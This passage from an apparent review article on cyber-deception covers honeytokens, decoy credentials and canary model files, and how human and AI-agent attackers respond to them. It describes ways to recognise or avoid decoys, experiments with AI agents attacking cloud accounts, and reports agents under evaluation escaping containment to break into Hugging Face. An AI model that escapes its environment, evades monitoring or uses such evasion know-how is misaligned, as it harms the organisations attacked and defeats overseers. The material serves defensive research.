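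For about half the participants, the researchers added 50 decoys. These answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attack on them failed. Some participants with decoys and some without also received a warning: "There may be deception on the network." This produced four groups. (The 2021 paper says at one point that the groups with decoys received the warning, which contradicts its own design.)

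The researchers recorded keystrokes, screens, network traffic and the participants' own reports. They excluded 16 people, mostly because of faulty data collection or a late start, which left 123.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
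| Detected EternalBlue attacks on real machines, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Participants who took valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Minutes until the first decoy alert, average | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Participants who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

EternalBlue is an exploit for a well-known flaw in Windows, which the researchers had left open on several machines.

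Participants who faced decoys reported far fewer successes. They also seem to have stolen less. Ten percent took valuable files, compared with 21% of those who faced no decoys. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), although the paper's discussion calls it significant.

Hardly anyone could tell the decoys from real machines. Where there were decoys, they made up half the machines, and 52% of the commands that named a machine's address named a decoy's, about what random choice would produce. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and also mistook several real machines for decoys. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," the participant wrote.

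All 60 people who faced decoys set off an alert before they reported breaking into a real machine. But a single packet of data was enough to trigger an alert, and anyone who scans a whole network sends packets to every machine on it. By contrast, a thief who finds a decoy key in a file can choose not to use it.

### What the warning changed

Participants warned about deception reached their first decoy sooner than those who weren't. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants were eager to find the deception, and one of these participants reported wasting a lot of time looking for it. With Metasploit, the most popular attack tool in the study, warned participants targeted an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for participants who faced decoys without a warning.

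But the warning halved the number of people who tried to log in to a decoy. The researchers interpret this as slower progress, since they saw no sign that the warned group deliberately avoided such logins. Whatever the reason, the drop matters for honeytokens because a login attempt is the study's closest equivalent to trying a stolen password. A thief who expects traps may set off more access alerts while looking around, but fewer use alerts.

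The warning had no statistically significant effect on participants who faced no decoys. Some still blamed their failures on traps that weren't there, and one wrote that the network "was filled with deception". The researchers suspect that their simulated network was too tidy and a real one would have more oddities for an attacker to mistake for traps.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The researchers compared the groups on many measures but left out the non-significant results for lack of space, so readers can't tell how many there were. The paper also contains statistical errors. In the group with neither decoys nor a warning, 53% of participants tried to use a stolen administrator account, compared with 25% in the group with both. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0034 for this difference, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.034.

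The conditions probably favoured the decoys too. Over half the participants said their usual jobs lasted a week or more, so having only one day may have made them hurry. They didn't have to evade defenders or worry about arrest. They also knew the exercise would test defensive software, so even those who received no warning may have suspected something. All the participants were human, and an AI agent might respond differently to the same warning.

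The participants returned for a second day under different conditions, which should show whether encountering decoys once makes people warier on the next network. The researchers were still analysing those results when Ferguson-Walter published her review in January 2022.

Her review also covers the Moonraker study, which placed the deception on the machines themselves, for example through false answers to commands. Significantly fewer participants completed their task when deception was present, and those who did took longer. They also spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as to real machines. The study supports the finding that deception slows attackers, but it can't show the effect of a warning because none of the participants knew about the deception.

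### Scanners that recognise decoy keys

A thief can also use software to find decoys. In *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off* (Ayrey, 2024), TruffleHog's developers announced that their scanner could recognise decoy keys from Thinkst's free service without using them. Ayrey noted that Thinkst's paid and self-hosted versions were protected from this detection. Fourteen months later, TruffleHog still didn't recognise Grafana's paid decoy keys.

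When TruffleHog does set off a decoy, Thinkst attaches a note to the alert saying that the activity doesn't look like a full-blown attack, according to Thinkst Canary's *Why am I seeing this note?*. The note may spare customers some worry when their own staff run the scanner. But the test at Grafana was part of a real attack, so it would be a mistake to ignore an alert because of the note.

Owners can make their decoy keys harder to recognise by issuing them from their own accounts, so that the keys have nothing in common with those of a public service. GitGuardian's *From vulnerability to advantage* describes a free tool that does this. Owners can also replace keys regularly, so that a list of known decoys soon goes out of date. Tracebit warns against planting a few keys by hand with no plan for maintaining them, because they quickly become stale.

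An attacker who avoids every decoy may still be detected when he tests the real keys. In *Sniffing out TruffleHog in AWS*, Brosnan describes how the security company Red Canary detected and contained a threat linked to the Salesloft Drift attack 28 days before the attack became public. Key tests are easy to miss in the logs, so detecting them probably depends on people who know what to look for.

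### Decoys fitted to their surroundings

*PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) presents a program that makes decoys appear to belong to a particular organisation. The program writes the organisation's domain, service names and cloud region into eight types of decoy, including AWS keys and configuration files. Weinberg generated one decoy of each type for each of four invented organisations and compared these 32 with 32 generic decoys made from templates.

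| Measure | Generic decoys | Fitted decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recognition, three simulated scanners combined | 39% | 13% |
| Chance of recognition, simulated machine-learning scanner alone | 54% | 16% |
| Correct format (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Fit with the organisation (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Overall believability (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Decoys with a believability of at least 0.65 | 2 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

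The test's design largely guaranteed the improvement. PHANTOM removes the nine telltale phrases, such as "example.com", that one simulated scanner looked for, and adds the references to the organisation that another looked for. The third scanner measured how random the values were. The paper calls the last row, which rises from 6.2% to 100%, "human acceptance", but no people judged the decoys. Weinberg acknowledges that a larger study with real security professionals would give stronger evidence.

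The test also treats any detection by a scanner as a failure, but thieves use scanners to find credentials. The owner wants TruffleHog to find the decoy and report it as a real key. If the scanner misses the decoy, the thief may never try it.

A more basic problem is that PHANTOM's AWS keys, as the paper describes them, are random strings that AWS never issued. Their IDs are also 21 characters long instead of the usual 20. If a thief tried one, it would fail without alerting anyone. To get an alert, an owner would have to insert a working decoy key into the text PHANTOM generates. Fitting decoys to their surroundings is still sensible, but this experiment doesn't show how many thieves it would fool.

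### What it costs to avoid decoys

**Using only secrets seen in use.** A patient intruder can watch which credentials the organisation's programs use, and then use only those. The intruder has to stay inside the network while watching, which gives the owner more time to notice. The intruder also misses secrets that are rarely used. If a program uses a password once a month, a week of watching has only about a 23% chance of catching it.

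The owner can respond by having a program use the decoys on a schedule. A script logged in to Columbia's bait Gmail accounts this way, although its purpose was to check for visitors. The owner then has to distinguish the script's logins from a thief's, which is difficult if the thief controls the machine that runs the script. Short-lived credentials are another defence, since a password the thief has observed may expire before he can use it.

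A thief can copy everything and study it at leisure on a computer with no internet connection, where beacons can't send alerts. But the copying itself can set off an access alert, and the thief can't check offline whether a password still works. If the owner changes passwords often, many will be useless by the time the thief tries them.

A thief who wants documents, code or model weights gives up much less by doing this. The owner then has to rely on detecting the copying or recognising the material later.

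A suspicious thief who rejects anything that looks stale or generic will also throw away real secrets, because real systems are full of old accounts and odd names. Suppose there are 90 real secrets and 10 decoys, and the thief rejects 8 of the decoys along with 27 of the real secrets. If he tries 10 of the remaining 65, he has about a 29% chance of hitting a decoy, compared with 67% if he hadn't rejected any. He is much safer but has given up 30% of the real secrets, and he is still certain to hit a decoy if he tries everything he kept.

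Besides making decoys more convincing, the owner can make real files and systems look like decoys. *The Tularosa Study* mentions earlier work on "fake honeypots", which are real systems disguised as traps to deter attackers. In practice, though, colleagues might also avoid a real file that looked like a decoy.

A thief who knows exactly which file he wants can ignore everything else, including decoys. An outsider has to learn where the file is and may touch decoys while looking for it. An insider may already know where it is, and by ignoring the rest, he may give up almost nothing except the other secrets he might have taken.

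Decoys elsewhere on the network are little use against such an insider. The owner can place them along the route to the target, or put false copies beside the real file. If there are three false copies and the thief can't tell them from the original, a random pick has a 75% chance of being a decoy. But the organisation's staff and programs need to know which copy is real, and the thief could learn that by watching which one they use.

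### The British trials and the case for publicity

The NCSC's trials of decoys in practice involved 121 organisations and 14 suppliers, and included ten product trials in settings from cloud services to industrial equipment, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*. Most participants thought decoys could be valuable, especially for detecting new kinds of attack, but the NCSC found a lack of measures showing what the decoys had achieved. It also warned that badly configured tools could give attackers a way in and create a false sense of security.

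Katie Barnett of Toro Solutions, quoted in ITPro's *How to use cyber-deception in your security strategy*, suggests judging deception by faster detection, greater confidence in alerts or a shorter time before intruders are found. These are hard to measure well because even 121 organisations may not suffer enough intrusions. If each had a 10% chance of an intrusion in a year, there would be about 12. If decoys caught 6 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 21% to 79%. The organisations would also need another way to find the intrusions the decoys missed. Hired attackers could provide more cases, as they did in the Tularosa study, but they may behave differently from criminals.

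Spending money and staff time on decoys is harder to justify without good figures. Zeltser writes in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* that security teams have treated decoys as optional, and that he hasn't seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require them.

The NCSC doesn't seem to have published detection rates from the trials since its December 2025 findings. Official interest has grown, though, and on 16 September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued its first guidance on decoys. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* that the guidance came out of discussions with the agency's threat hunters and penetration testers. An agency official called decoys a cheap and reliable way to detect intruders already inside a network.

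Infosecurity Magazine reported that 90% of organisations prefer not to advertise their use of decoys. The NCSC thinks some may be missing an opportunity, because attackers who believe they face decoys seem to become less confident.

The Tularosa results give some support to organisations publicising decoys they really have, since participants who faced decoys and knew they might be present generally made the least progress. The results give little support to bluffing, because the warning alone had no significant effect. They also don't show that publicity would persuade attackers to choose another victim, since the participants were paid to attack the network they were given.

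Publicity could also make use alerts less likely, if the fall in login attempts reflects what thieves would do with stolen passwords. An organisation that relies mainly on decoy keys therefore has more reason to keep its decoys secret than one whose decoys respond to any contact. If it does disclose them, it should probably say only that it uses decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect that revealing the product, its location or its settings would make decoys less effective, and the red team's fourth visit suggests they are right.

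## AI agents as intruders in tests with decoy credentials

Every attacker in the Tularosa study was a person, but an intruder may now be an AI agent. In an agent, a language model repeatedly picks an action, carries it out with software tools and reads the result. An agent can read thousands of files without getting tired, which might help it spot decoys, but it might also try every credential it finds, including decoys.

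AWS seems to have met an agent that did the latter. In December 2026 it described an intruder on a server in MadPot, its network of decoy servers. The server appeared to offer tools to AI agents, and one tool returned false cloud credentials. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that the intruder chose that tool in 348 milliseconds and tested the credentials within ten seconds, whereas Grafana's first attacker took an hour and three quarters. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. According to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026), AWS thinks a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and a fixed script couldn't have used them. Even so, AWS has only moderate confidence that the intruder was autonomous.

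### Tracebit's benchmark

In June 2026, Tracebit published a much larger, controlled test in which it had ten leading AI models attack a live AWS account, in 951 runs altogether. Tracebit sells decoys, and when it announced the study it called AI attackers an "existential threat" to a company like itself, so it had a strong commercial interest in the result.

A follow-up paper from July, Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), describes what appears to be the same account. The account held about 300 resources that looked like a company's live systems, with deliberate mistakes that opened ten routes of attack. Each agent started with a low-privilege key and was told to act as a red teamer, explore the whole account, do as much as it could without destroying anything, and be stealthy where possible. In the July tests, the decoy was an entry in AWS's Secrets Manager, a store for passwords and keys.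 The entry raised an alert when an agent read it.

Smith (2026), in *New Features*, reports that 95.9% of the agents that gained administrator rights in the June study touched a decoy before their first critical action. The median first touch came in under two minutes. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, at one point applies the 95.9% to all 951 runs but later limits it to "compromising runs", which agrees with Smith.

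Brucato adds that agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator rights, and that the decoys gave a median warning of 8 minutes before the first critical action. If those 8 minutes start when the agent touches the decoy, the usual delay of 2.5 to 5 minutes in AWS's logs would leave the defender 3 to 5.5 minutes. Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, thinks even 8 minutes is uncomfortably short for noticing, understanding and containing an attack.

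If the June instructions were like July's, they also made the agent more likely to open the decoys. An agent that explores a whole account will probably open them along with everything else, unlike one sent to fetch a single known file.

The results may not last either. Tracebit reports in *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) that it has already found more capable models harder to deceive. The company set nine kinds of trap meant to waste the agents' time or steer them away from real targets. OpenAI's Astra still achieved at least one objective in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Claude Opus, 2 of 10 for GLM and none of 40 for the other four models combined. Each model had only ten runs, and the comparison measures how well the traps distracted the agents, not whether Astra set off fewer alerts.

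Tracebit has also planted text in decoys to trigger an agent's safety rules. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that this cut the share of runs that completed any attack route from 91% to 15%. However, Tracebit hadn't tested models with their safety rules removed.

### What happens when an agent expects decoys

Smith reports that warning agents of possible deception cut full compromise from 20% of runs to 3%. In the July paper, full compromise means gaining administrator rights and planting a lasting way back in. The comparison used 599 scored runs under four conditions. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, calls the study a replication of Tularosa, so the conditions were presumably the same four combinations of decoys and warnings. If the runs were evenly divided, each condition had about 150,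 and full compromises would have fallen from 30 to 4 or 5, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

Smith, Brucato and Cox give no figure for the warning's effect on detection, which is just as important. The warning could have made agents avoid decoys, or it could have made them look for decoys, as it seems to have done with some of the human red teamers. If an agent gives up without setting off an alert, the owner has avoided the damage but doesn't know that someone holds a working key to the account and can try again with a better model or a different prompt.

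Cox points out that defenders can't use the warning directly, because they don't write the attacker's prompt. Tracebit's October study suggests a way around this. The researchers planted a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys. For four of the models, the number of runs that achieved an objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents treated the report as true and stopped early. Anyone using this method would have to make sure the report didn't mislead their own staff and software.

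Other evidence suggests that suspicion alone changes little. hrbrmstr describes a test in which researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai showed 174 invented file listings, server logs and similar items to 21 models. The models had to mark which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps.

| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Fell for traps | about 37% | about 78% |
| Spotted real weaknesses | about 44% | about 77% |

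The models found more of the real weaknesses, but they seem to have been about as willing to attack a trap. They often recognised the danger, but when a model had flagged something as suspicious in its reasoning, it still chose to attack about 73% of the time. One model called a file named passwords.txt an obvious honeypot and then continued the attack.

The Horizon3.ai researchers said the conflict with Tracebit's result needed further study. One possible explanation is that each of their models gave a single answer, with no tools and nothing at stake, while an agent in a live account has to succeed at many steps. Suppose a full compromise takes five steps and a warning lowers the chance of success at each from 72.5% to 50%. The overall chance then falls from about 20% to 3%.

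Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, found a similar gap between suspicion and action in complete attacks on web applications. They used ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies adopted within weeks of its release in July 2026, and told it to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts. It still reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it correctly called another item a decoy.

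Specific knowledge helps an agent much more. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the clues to look for, and in 19% when it didn't. The human red team that read a decoy product's user guide had a similar advantage. The honeypots in the agent test were whole machines running published software, which may have more recognisable features than a single well-made key.

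### Decoys beside the route and decoys on it

Tracebit's agents had to search a large account for a way to gain more rights. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested what happens when an agent can get what it wants without searching far. He built a small web service that held invented records and released them only to programs with a valid key. The service also had a debug page, meant for developers, that displayed the real key by mistake.

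In the first study, the decoys were elsewhere on the service: a backup file containing a decoy key, and an outdated internal interface mentioned in the service's documentation. In one version, the interface also led to an endless series of pages. An agent running a fairly small model, with 9.7 billion parameters, ignored all the decoys in both versions. It read the real key on the debug page and exported the records in six requests.

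Ghifiardi ran each version only once, so the study shows that an agent can ignore decoys but not how often it will. Chance clearly mattered, because the same agent failed in a third run with no decoys. It found the key but kept requesting the wrong address until time ran out.

In the second study, Ghifiardi put the decoy where the leak had been. An agent using an even smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, attacked the service 20 times under each of three conditions. Anyone who used the decoy key lost access for 15 minutes.

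| Condition | What the debug page returned | Runs in which the agent exported the records | Runs in which the system cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | An error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Decoy in place of the leak | A decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the one run where the system didn't cut the agent off, the agent read the decoy page but then presented a credential that the service didn't recognise.

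Closing the leak stopped every export, so adding a decoy couldn't prevent any more. Ghifiardi concludes that fixing the weakness prevented the theft and the decoy contributed detection. That is right for this experiment, where the agent had no other obvious way to get a valid key once the leak was closed. But on a system with a second weakness, cutting off an intruder at the first decoy might stop it from finding that weakness.

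A third study provides some support for this. Ghifiardi gave a simulated attacker a valid key and had it log in to a decoy service. Within 303 milliseconds of the start of that login, the system refused the attacker's next attempt to export the records, even though the key was valid. Another client then completed all 100 of its requests. The attacker was a script that followed fixed steps and was written to trigger the decoy, so the study tested only the system's response.

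The two agent studies suggest that decoys need to be placed where an attacker has to look. Tracebit's agents had to read through an account's secrets to make progress, so decoys among those secrets were hard to avoid. Ghifiardi's first agent didn't need a backup file because it already had a key. He told the agents in the second study which pages to explore, so the result of 19 out of 20 doesn't show how often an agent would have found the decoy by itself. He also warns that larger commercial models might behave differently, and that 0 exports in 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

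An owner who knows about a leak should close it. She can then put a decoy key in its place, since a thief who has read about that kind of mistake will check there first. A leak she doesn't know about is a harder problem, because an agent that finds it may never encounter her decoys.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI's advice

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI discussed the incident at the Black Hat security conference in August. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) transcribes its advice that defenders use honeytokens and other deception to make agents doubt what they find. An agent with a stolen credential would have to consider whether it works or will set off an alert, and this "uncertainty ultimately slows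 down an attacker". Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) confirms that deception was one of the few recommendations OpenAI made in the talk.

Hugging Face doesn't credit decoys with helping to catch OpenAI's agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset let the intruder run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face noticed because its monitoring system, which used language models to sort security data, found related signals. The disclosure mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity", but this seems to mean distracting actions by the attacker.

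Cox quotes a later account in which Hugging Face said that the monitoring system's alert was not rated urgent enough to call the staff on duty, which delayed the response. The staff also had to connect thousands of weak signals, because the agents' many failed attempts hid the successful one. An alert from a decoy would have been easier to interpret.

Cox goes through eleven steps of the attack, six on OpenAI's systems and five on Hugging Face's, and describes Tracebit decoys that might have raised an alert at each. For example, the agents exploited one flaw to read the secrets of a container (an isolated package in which a program runs) and another to run code. A separate decoy credential in each container could have shown which containers the agents had entered. Cox admits that these are a seller's claims about what would have happened. They are plausible where the agents were collecting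 and trying credentials, but nobody tested the claims in this intrusion.

OpenAI's advice also involves a trade-off, because an agent that doubts its credentials may try fewer of them. Suppose it finds 20, of which 2 are decoys and 1 opens the system it wants. If it tries all 20, it gets in but sets off an alert. If doubt makes it stop after five random tries, its chance of getting in falls to 25% and the chance of an alert to about 45%. This problem is mostly avoided if the decoys raise an alert when the agent reads them.

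### When the owner's own agents take the bait

An organisation's own AI agents weaken the assumption that only intruders touch decoys. Smith notes that coding agents run on engineers' laptops with real cloud credentials and read everything they can reach, including decoys.

In Ghifiardi's fourth study, several attacking agents and one legitimate agent used the service at the same time. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but in one session it opened the debug page, used the decoy key it found there instead, and lost access. In another session, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the decoy and didn't use it. Two sessions are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the first shows that an agent can use a decoy key without any harmful purpose.

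Even a low rate of accidental triggers by agents could produce more false alerts than real ones. The organisation in the earlier example had 1,000 honeytokens and 0.05 real alerts a year. Suppose it has 200 engineers, each with an agent that has a 1% chance per year of accidentally triggering a decoy. The agents alone would cause two false positives a year, and only about 2% of alerts would be real. Preventing 95% of those accidents would raise the share of real alerts to about a third.

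The rate will depend on what the agents do. Tracebit argues in its July paper that an agent fixing a particular fault will usually read only the secret it needs, while an attacker's agent is more likely to list and read all the secrets. That distinction would no longer hold if an engineer asked an agent to tidy up a whole account.

Owners can tell their own agents to avoid the decoys. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests adding a decoy tool server to a coding agent's settings and then listing it among the servers the agent must not contact. Tracebit sells a feature that teaches approved agents to avoid its decoys and labels alerts by whether an approved agent caused them.

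Both methods could help an intruder. Someone who breaks into an engineer's laptop may be able to read the agent's settings and learn which items to avoid. An intruder could also take over the approved agent or run the same product from the stolen account. Staff who have learned to dismiss alerts from approved agents might then ignore a real attack. It would be safer to keep investigating those alerts and use the label only to decide which to look at first.

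AI attackers can act so quickly that the owner may have to respond before anyone can investigate, which makes false positives more harmful. In another session of Ghifiardi's fourth study, the system cut off three attacking agents between 39 and 59 seconds after they received the decoy key. It refused their 58 later requests while the other agents kept their access. He recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with a limited, reversible measure, such as a 15-minute block on one client. Such a block would disrupt a legitimate agent only slightly, but an attacker could wait it out unless someone investigated in the meantime.

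Roh and colleagues tested a way to respond to attackers without alerting them. When a client used a planted credential, requested a decoy page or attacked a page the defender had expected to be a target, their system sent all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. ARTEX broke into 20 of 40 applications without this defence and none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. Honeytokens were one of several triggers, so the result can't be attributed to them alone. In about half of the defended runs, the attack succeeded against the copy. The system could fail if an attack succeeded before the attacker was identified, or if the attacker returned from a new address.

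The same response could cause trouble if it caught a legitimate agent. Once moved to a copy, the agent could keep working normally and save its results where nobody would look for them. An agent that loses access will usually report an error instead, which gives its user a reason to ask what happened.

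## Model files that send an alert when loaded

Someone who steals an AI model wants the file that holds its weights and may never try a planted password or cloud key, so it makes sense to turn a model file into a decoy. NVIDIA's blog post *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a "canary model" that works normally but sends a beacon when someone loads it.

The post has no date. NVIDIA made its example file with the machine-learning library scikit-learn, using version 1.1.3, which came out in October 2022. A copy on another blog, also titled *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* (2024), shows that the post was public by September 2024.

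### How loading a file can run code

Model weights are numbers that a program multiplies and adds to produce an answer, and that arithmetic cannot open a network connection. Loading a stolen model can therefore trigger an alert only if the file contains something besides weights, or if the software that runs the model sends the alert.

A model file in the pickle format can run code when it is loaded. Pickle saves a Python object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Most instructions restore a number or a piece of text, but some tell Python to call a named function. An attacker can name `exec`, which runs text as Python code, so that anyone who loads the file runs the attacker's code. Files made by PyTorch and NumPy, two libraries widely used in AI research, can also contain pickles.

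Most security research on pickle has dealt with criminals who exploit it to spread malware. NVIDIA's staff asked whether they could use the same weakness "for good."

### The stages of NVIDIA's trap

James Ruiz, a cadet at the US Military Academy, built the prototype with NVIDIA's security staff. It has four stages:

1. The owner registers a unique internet name with Thinkst and attaches a note saying where the decoy will go.
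2. A program inserts a call to `exec` into a working model file. The inserted code looks up the unique name, and the model still does everything it did before.
3. The owner puts the altered file where no authorised user needs it. In NVIDIA's example this is a cloud storage folder, and the file is called super_secret_model.pkl.
4. Someone downloads the file and loads it. The computer looks up the name, and Thinkst sends the owner an alert with the note attached.

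The published code is only a sketch. The functions that alter and upload the file are empty, and a mismatched argument name would stop the program before it reached them.

NVIDIA imagines a decoy in a private repository for months until an alert leads staff to the faulty setting that let an intruder in. But the alert comes when the intruder loads the file, which may be long after he copied it. By then he may also have copied the real models in the same repository.

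NVIDIA suggests that the inserted code could also collect details about the thief's machine. That would weaken the owner's legal position, as it does with decoy documents. The company also proposes adding beacons to models in normal use to track who loads them. Such a model isn't a honeytoken, because every legitimate user sets off the signal. A malware scanner may well flag the file, too.

### How a thief can load a model without an alert

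A thief can use a tool that comes with Python to list a pickle's instructions without running them. NVIDIA's printout of the altered file shows `exec` in plain text. The code that follows is compressed, which probably hides the domain name, but the call to `exec` is enough to make a careful reader suspicious.

Newer software may check model files automatically. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default refused to call functions outside an approved list when it loads a file. Loading a canary model in PyTorch's format would then produce an error naming the forbidden function, revealing the trap to the thief without alerting the owner.

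The safetensors format removes the problem because its files contain no instructions to run. Each file starts with a list of the model's arrays, giving the name, shape and position of each, and the rest is numbers. NVIDIA says that safer formats like this one are preferable and offers its trap to organisations that still have reasons to use pickle. An organisation that has switched to safetensors could keep one pickle file as a decoy, but the file would stand out unless it looked like a leftover from an older project.

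A thief can also load the file on a computer with no internet connection, save the weights as safetensors, and run the new file anywhere. The owner's precautions can block the signal too. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes sites with devices that let data pass in only one direction. A model loaded inside such a site might be unable to reach Thinkst's server, although the owner could run a name server there and watch its records.

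The people most likely to trigger a canary model are therefore hurried or careless, such as an employee who tries a file at home or a criminal who loads whatever he finds. A state intelligence agency would probably examine stolen files on isolated machines. NVIDIA reports no tests with intruders, so the share of thieves who would trigger the beacon is unknown.

### Decoy checkpoints that raise an alert when read

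A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during or after training. The owner can put a decoy checkpoint in storage and set an alert for when anyone accesses it. The alert works regardless of the file's format or what the thief does with it later, because he has to read the file to copy it.

The alert depends on a log that records reads, and the owner often has to switch that log on.

| What the intruder does | Log that records it | Whether a cloud customer can see it |
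|---|---|---|
| Reads a decoy in cloud storage | The storage service's record of file reads | Yes, but on AWS the customer has to turn it on and pay for it |
| Reads a decoy on a rented machine's disk | The machine's operating-system audit log | Yes, if the customer has set it up |
| Copies the rented machine's whole disk through the cloud account | The account's log of administrative requests | Yes, but it doesn't show which files the intruder then opens |
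| Asks a cloud key service to decrypt the decoy | The key service's request log | Yes. AWS records these requests by default, and Google Cloud does so if the customer turns the log on |
| Breaks into the cloud company and reads its storage directly | The cloud company's internal logs | Usually only if the company shares them |

An AI company controls all of these logs on its own servers, but an intruder with administrator powers might control them too. A decoy's alert needs the same protection that *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends for records of sensitive actions, which is storage in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones.

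Developers also put models on other companies' machines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires such partners to have security equivalent to its own. Its examples of security measures include audit logs and access limits but not decoys. A developer that wanted a decoy on a partner's machines would need the partner to forward the alerts.

Decoys have an advantage where there is too much traffic to inspect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods that work in ordinary company networks may be infeasible at the speeds AI requires. Watching for reads of one decoy file takes much less work, and AWS lets customers log reads of only the files they choose.

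The size of a model can give the owner time to act on the alert. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief needs about 2 hours and 13 minutes to send out a one-terabyte file. If the alert takes five minutes, as AWS's logs often do, less than 4% of the file has been sent by then. At 100 gigabits per second, sending the whole file takes 80 seconds. In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Such limits make a decoy's alert more useful because the thief is more likely to still be copying when staff respond.

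The thief can shorten the transfer by storing each weight less precisely. RAND notes that models with only 4 bits per weight still perform decently. A one-terabyte model that used 16 bits per weight would shrink to 250 gigabytes, which would take about 33 minutes to transfer at 1 gigabit per second.

The owner's security programs can cause false positives. RAND advises companies either to prevent unauthorised copies of weights or to regularly search their networks for them, and such a search is likely to find the decoy. A program that only lists file names won't set off an alert that triggers on reading, but the owner has to exempt one that opens each file to check its contents, as she would a backup program that copies whole repositories.

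Some thieves will never touch a decoy checkpoint. An intruder who controls a computer running the model may be able to copy the weights from its memory, or may find the real file's location in the settings of the program that loads it.

### Decoy decryption keys

Companies can encrypt weights so that a copied file is useless without a key. If the key is just a string in a settings file, a thief can copy it and try it on his own computer, where a decoy key would raise no alert.

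A key management service, by contrast, keeps the master key inside the service, and a program reading a file sends it a request to decrypt what the program needs. An owner can encrypt the decoy checkpoint with a master key that nothing else uses, so any request to use that key shows that someone is trying to open the decoy. RAND already recommends this kind of service for the keys to real weights, so a company that follows its advice has most of the necessary equipment.

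This use alert still works after the encrypted decoy has left the owner's systems, as long as the thief contacts the key service to unlock it and has credentials that the service recognises. Without those credentials, the thief can't open the file, but the owner's log may not record the failed attempt.

With some cloud storage, the same key also produces an access alert. When a customer encrypts a file on AWS with her own master key, the storage service asks the key service to decrypt the file each time someone reads it. The request appears in the key service's log even if the customer hasn't turned on the storage log. (An optional AWS setting that cuts down on these requests can hide some reads, so the owner shouldn't use it for the decoy.)

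The owner has to decide whether the service should grant the request. If the service denies it, the contents stay hidden and AWS still logs the attempt, but the denial may warn the thief. If the service grants it, the thief gets a file, which has to look like a model.

### What makes a decoy checkpoint believable

As with decoy documents, the details a thief sees before reading the file matter most. For a model file, these are usually its name, size, date and folder. Convincing contents help later, because a thief who believes he has the real model may stop looking for it.

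A decoy of a few gigabytes would not fool a thief looking for a leading model. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up a terabyte, and RAND said in 2024 that some leading models were already that large or larger. Ordinary cloud storage for a terabyte costs roughly $23 a month, so a full-sized decoy is affordable, though space on the fast disks used for training costs more. As IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out, weights of this size are harder to smuggle out unnoticed, and copying a decoy takes time the thief could have spent copying the real ones.

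The name super_secret_model.pkl is fine for a demonstration, but a real checkpoint is more likely to be named after a training run and a step number. Large models are usually split into dozens of files, so the decoy should be too. The owner also has to replace the decoy from time to time, because a two-year-old checkpoint is less tempting than one from last month. NVIDIA's claim that canary models need no maintenance therefore seems too optimistic.

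RAND's example of a decoy is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server. But RAND also tells companies at the same security level to keep weights in a few centrally managed places, so a thief who knows that a company follows this rule may be suspicious of a copy stored elsewhere. Or he may think an engineer broke the rule, which is a believable mistake. A decoy in the central store would look more natural, but more of the company's own programs would come across it.

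**Behaviour when run.** The owner has several choices:

| Contents of the decoy | How the thief could find out | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | The model produces nonsense | Almost none |
| A public model with a new name | The numbers match the public copy | Almost none |
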